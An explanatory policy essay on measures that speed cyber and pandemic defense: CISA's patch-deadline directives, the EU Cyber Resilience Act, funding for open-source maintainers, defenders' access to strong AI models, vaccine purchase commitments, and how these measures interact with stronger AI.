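Extra time before the next generation of attacks helps a hospital only if someone uses it to replace old machines and train staff. Let's Encrypt's free certificates and GitHub's two-factor requirement each made a defense spread much faster. Governments and companies have tried similar measures for patches and vaccines, with mixed results.

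### Deadlines for federal agencies

In November 2021 CISA issued *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive requiring civilian US agencies to fix the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog by set dates. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws assigned an ID before 2021. CISA grants no waivers. An agency that can't apply a fix in time has to take the machine off its network or isolate it, so old equipment isn't exempt.

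The order seems to have worked fairly well. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, 2023) reported that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at the agencies. It had fallen by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but didn't have to follow the order. If both groups had started at 50 percent, the agencies would have ended at 14 percent and the others at about 35 percent.

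Both groups could see the same catalog and had CISA's scans, so the gap between them is better evidence that the order worked than the 72 percent alone. But CISA was judging its own program and didn't publish the starting levels. Agencies that began with more neglected machines would have had more easy improvements to make.

Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), an outside study, also found that agencies under the order were more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's deadlines. It puts the difference at 63 percent, although Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* gives the figure as 56 percent. Across all organizations, only 40 percent of the listed flaws were fixed on time. If the rate outside the order was roughly the same, agencies fixed between 62 and 65 percent on time and missed the deadline for more than a third.

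According to SecurityWeek, the order had no penalties for missed deadlines, so fear of punishment can't explain the improvement. It may have helped that the catalog settled arguments about what to fix first, and that CISA could see each agency's progress on a shared dashboard. GAO has recommended that CISA improve the quality of the dashboard's data.

Monitoring compliance with an order costs more than writing it. The Record's *CISA* reports that Eric Goldstein, then a senior CISA official, told Congress in 2023 that agencies had cut their exposure from internet-facing listed flaws by 79 percent in a year. He also warned that a significant budget cut would be "catastrophic" because CISA could no longer sustain programs such as the dashboard.

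### A three-day limit

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued a stricter order, partly because attackers were using AI, as Satter (2026), in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, reports. The new limit depends on the machine as well as the flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) uses four risk factors:

- The machine is publicly exposed, for example on the internet.
- The flaw is in CISA's catalog, so attackers are known to have used it.
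- An attacker could automate every step of the attack.
- The attack would give total control of the machine, rather than partial control.

InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*, from a security contractor, reproduces the limits for all sixteen combinations. They reduce to five rules.

| Risk factors present | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| In the catalog, with at most one other factor | 14 days |
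| Not in the catalog, but exposed and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Exposed only, or automatable on an unexposed machine and not in the catalog | 60 days |
| None, or total control only | Next major upgrade or rebuild |

For the most dangerous combinations, agencies also have to check whether an attacker has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes CISA's guidance for this check. Staff should identify the affected systems within two hours of the flaw's listing, preserve evidence before they patch, and finish a report within 72 hours.

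The order tries to free time for urgent patches by letting agencies postpone the rest, but it doesn't give them more staff. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1 percent of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. If attackers have an exploit a day after a patch is released, installing the patch in 3 days instead of the median of 43 that Verizon reports cuts the exposure from 42 days to 2.

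In practice, agencies can have more than three days to patch after a fix comes out. During the PHP emergency in October, CISA listed the two flaws five days after the fix and gave agencies three more days. An agency that used all of that time would have patched eight days after the fix and twelve days after the first known attack attempts. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that it was still unclear two days before the deadline how many attacks had succeeded.

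Several specialists doubt that agencies can meet the new deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and says the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. Cybersecurity Dive notes that software makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency might have to go without an important system until the patch is ready. Many agencies also have small security teams and incomplete records of their machines.

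CISA's Chris Butera disagrees, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. He thinks agencies can meet the deadline despite severe cuts to their budgets and staff, and says this is why CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours.

Agencies may also lack the information they need to apply the rules. According to the order, CISA publishes its assessment of three of the four factors for every numbered flaw. But Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA's assessments covered only 45.8 percent of these flaws, so agencies must judge automation and control for the rest. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells such assessments.

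Agencies have to start meeting the limits on December 7, 2026, so there are no results yet. FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers that serve the government to adopt matching rules by the same date. CISA plans to review the limits every year and may shorten them. Hospitals, schools and private companies don't have to follow the order, although CISA (2026) recommends its approach to any organization.

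### Making manufacturers responsible

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on companies that sell software or devices containing it, such as routers, cameras and operating systems. This partly corrects the bad incentives that Anderson and Moore describe, because a manufacturer that leaves its customers exposed can face a large fine. The law also requires far fewer organizations to act than a rule for every customer would.

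Under the act, a company may not put a product with a known exploitable vulnerability on the market. It must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Where suitable, the product must install these updates automatically by default, with a way to turn this off. Breaking the main rules can cost a company €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

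The act became law in December 2024. Its timetable set September 11, 2026, as the date for companies to begin reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Most of the other duties, including automatic updates, apply from December 11, 2027. It is therefore too early to measure whether the act makes products safer.

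When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to €29 billion and savings of €180 billion to €290 billion a year from fewer security incidents. Both estimates come from the institution that wanted the law, and the savings are much harder to predict than the costs.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will do little for a hospital with an old scanner, because medical devices, like cars, fall under separate EU laws. The act's update rules don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, but manufacturers must still report exploited flaws in those products. A factory that turns off automatic updates will still have to install each patch itself.

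Volunteers who write open-source software without selling it are also exempt. But a company that builds their code into a product must tell them about any vulnerability it finds in that code, and share the fix if it writes one. This could relieve some of the pressure on maintainers if companies send good fixes and not just more reports.

### Paying people to fix open-source software

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. The OpenSSL project had one full-time worker and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Technology companies then paid for two full-time developers through the Linux Foundation.

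Alpha-Omega, which started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google, tries to provide such help before a disaster. It pays for security staff at organizations that many other projects depend on, such as the foundation behind the Python programming language. Anthropic split its $4 million for open-source groups between Alpha-Omega and its parent organization ($2.5 million) and the Apache Software Foundation ($1.5 million). Germany funds similar work through its Sovereign Tech Agency.

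The evidence that paying open-source maintainers speeds up patching is weak. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of its customers, 60 percent of maintainers said they were unpaid. Paid maintainers were 55 percent more likely to follow important security practices. But companies may prefer to pay people whose projects are already well run, and Tidelift had an interest in the result. A better test would compare how quickly similar projects patch flaws with and without a grant.

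The cost of helping looks modest. Anthropic's dashboard showed roughly 4,460 reported flaws without a known patch in November, and about 150 new reports had arrived each week since May. If a paid engineer could complete two fixes a week, about 45 engineers would clear the existing flaws in a year and another 75 would keep up with new ones. At $200,000 a year each, these 120 engineers would cost $24 million a year, less than a quarter of the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic promised for Glasswing. Two fixes a week is a guess, and engineers new to a project would probably start more slowly.

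Maintainers also can't safely accept help from just anyone. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years and became one of its maintainers, then hid a backdoor in it. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Paying people through an established foundation reduces this risk, but existing maintainers still have to spend time training them and reviewing their work.

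### Access to strong models, and help using them

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that giving defenders a strong model does little unless they also get the staff, money and tools to use it. A hospital, for example, needs people who can supervise a new tool and connect it to the hospital's systems without disrupting care. Ee and Kraprayoon expect security companies to neglect such customers, who form a small and fragmented market. They also warn that higher pay for specialists won't help much as long as training new ones takes years.

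One proposal is a government program modeled on Operation Warp Speed. The program would first decide which defenders to help, favoring services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water and electricity, and companies with many customers, such as cloud providers. It would then help turn general AI models into tools for these organizations and test them on digital copies of real systems, so that a mistake wouldn't shut down a water plant. Finally, it would send engineers to set the tools up. The proposal's closest existing example is UPGRADE, a US program that is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and patch security flaws in hospital systems. The proposal cites no results from UPGRADE yet.

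The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any restriction on access. It argues that attackers will get comparable models anyway, so restrictions mainly hurt smaller defenders, who get access last or never. For example, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, every user lost access, including American defenders.

R Street cites tests by the startup Aisle to show that attackers already have good alternatives. All eight of the openly available models Aisle tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and searching millions of lines without knowing where to look is much harder. R Street also notes that Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, scored 66.6 percent on the CyberGym test, compared with 83.1 percent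 for Mythos Preview. That gap is substantial, since Mythos failed about half as often.

R Street is right that withholding Mythos from some defenders has a drawback. Mosk found that companies with Mythos disclosed many more flaws than companies without it, and a small software maker or an independent researcher could have used the model at once. R Street's example is a bank that scans its source code, where it has an advantage over an outside attacker. But a hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so it gains more when those companies have the model and it has someone to install their patches than when it has the model itself.

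Ee and Kraprayoon accept that restrictions slow the spread of benefits and divide organizations into those with access and those without. They also estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, so a head start for defenders doesn't last long. The main disagreement is over whether the market will bring good tools to weak defenders without help. Small organizations have long patched late, which suggests that the market often won't, even when the tools are for sale.

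### Buying vaccines before they are ready

A company may not build a large vaccine factory if it doubts that anyone will pay for the doses. In an advance purchase commitment, governments or donors promise to buy a product if it meets agreed standards. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion under such a commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. In return for a subsidy on early doses, manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose.

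The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder compared this vaccine with one against rotavirus, which became available around the same time without such a commitment. In the countries that qualified for help, coverage with the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than coverage with the rotavirus vaccine did. A comparison of two vaccines can't rule out other causes. The pneumococcal vaccines were also already in late development, so the result is evidence that commitments speed up production and delivery, but it is little evidence about whether they speed up invention.

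Buyers can also commit to the wrong product. The US government stockpiled tecovirimat for smallpox years before the mpox trials raised doubts about it.

Regulators can save time by relying on what they already know about a vaccine platform, a technology that manufacturers can adapt to different viruses. Flu vaccines change every year without a new large trial. On June 30, 2022, the FDA asked for Covid boosters that matched the newest Omicron variants, and it authorized them 62 days later. Moderna's original vaccine was authorized 342 days after the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. Because the FDA relied on tests in mice and human data from a slightly different booster, people knew less about how much better the new boosters would work.

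US policy has since become more favorable to platforms in some ways and less favorable in others. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA formally recognize a platform, so that a company can reuse data from an approved product. The agency recognized Sarepta's gene therapy technology in June 2025, then withdrew the recognition the next month after patients died. In May 2025, the agency said it would generally expect new randomized trials before approving Covid vaccines for healthy people under 65.

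Standing trial networks have some of the clearest benefits. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient on March 19, 2020, using hospitals and research staff that the health service already had. On June 16, 89 days later, the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Doctors could start using it immediately because hospitals had it in stock. RECOVERY also found that hydroxychloroquine didn't help, which saved doctors from wasting effort on it.

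Keeping factories ready is harder. In 2012 the US government contracted with Emergent BioSolutions to have a Baltimore plant available for emergencies. When the plant had to make two Covid vaccines in 2021, workers contaminated one with ingredients from the other and ruined up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had to be destroyed because of poor quality control. A factory probably needs regular work to keep its staff skilled, and providing that work costs more than reserving the building.

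In 2023 the European Union agreed to pay several manufacturers up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses annually, or about 50 cents for each dose of capacity. No pandemic has yet tested this arrangement.

### Can these policies replace stronger AI?

Most of these policies can protect people with the AI that exists today. To see how they interact with a stronger model, suppose a team can complete 100 fixes a month and has a backlog of 1,200, to which existing tools add 50 a month. A government grant would double the team's capacity, and a stronger model would find enough flaws to keep the team busy even then. The table shows how many fixes the team would complete in a year.

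| | Existing AI | Stronger AI from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| With the grant | 1,800 | 2,400 |

Without the grant, the stronger model adds nothing because the team is already working at full capacity. The grant adds 600 fixes even without a new model. With the grant, the team runs out of existing work after eight months, so the stronger model adds another 600. In this sense policy and capability are complements, and a year's delay in AI does more harm once adoption improves.

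That isn't a reason to avoid the grant. A team with the grant and existing AI completes 50% more fixes than a team with the stronger model and no grant. If the stronger model will be delayed anyway, the grant makes defenders better off, although it also increases how much they gain from the model when it arrives.

With vaccines, the effect depends on how long the outbreak lasts. Suppose an outbreak ends after 300 days and a vaccine takes 342 days to develop. The vaccine arrives too late, so a 60-day design delay makes no difference to that outbreak. If platform approval and ready factories cut that time to 100 days, the same delay removes 60 of the 200 days the vaccine would have been available.

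Some policies reduce the need for discovery instead. Taking a machine off the public internet may give an agency more time to patch it under BOD 26-04, and also makes it harder to attack through flaws that nobody knows about yet. Better ventilation removes airborne viruses that no laboratory has identified. These measures replace some of what stronger AI would do, whereas faster patching and faster vaccine approval still require someone to develop a patch or vaccine first. Disconnecting machines has limits, though, because a hospital needs many of its machines to communicate.

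Governments often fail to fund these policies even when they cost little compared with the harm they could prevent. CISA is asking agencies to work faster after severe cuts to their staff, and HHS began winding down its mRNA vaccine projects in 2025.

Policies are also slow to take effect. The Cyber Resilience Act was proposed in September 2022, and its main duties start more than five years later. BOD 26-04, by contrast, gave agencies 180 days. During a one-year delay in frontier AI, governments could issue orders to their own agencies and fund maintainers, but they could hardly write and enforce a new law on product safety.

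AI progress also influences the policies. CyberScoop reports that BOD 26-04 reflects priorities in an executive order on AI that President Trump had signed the week before. If stronger models hadn't alarmed officials, agencies might still have the older deadlines.
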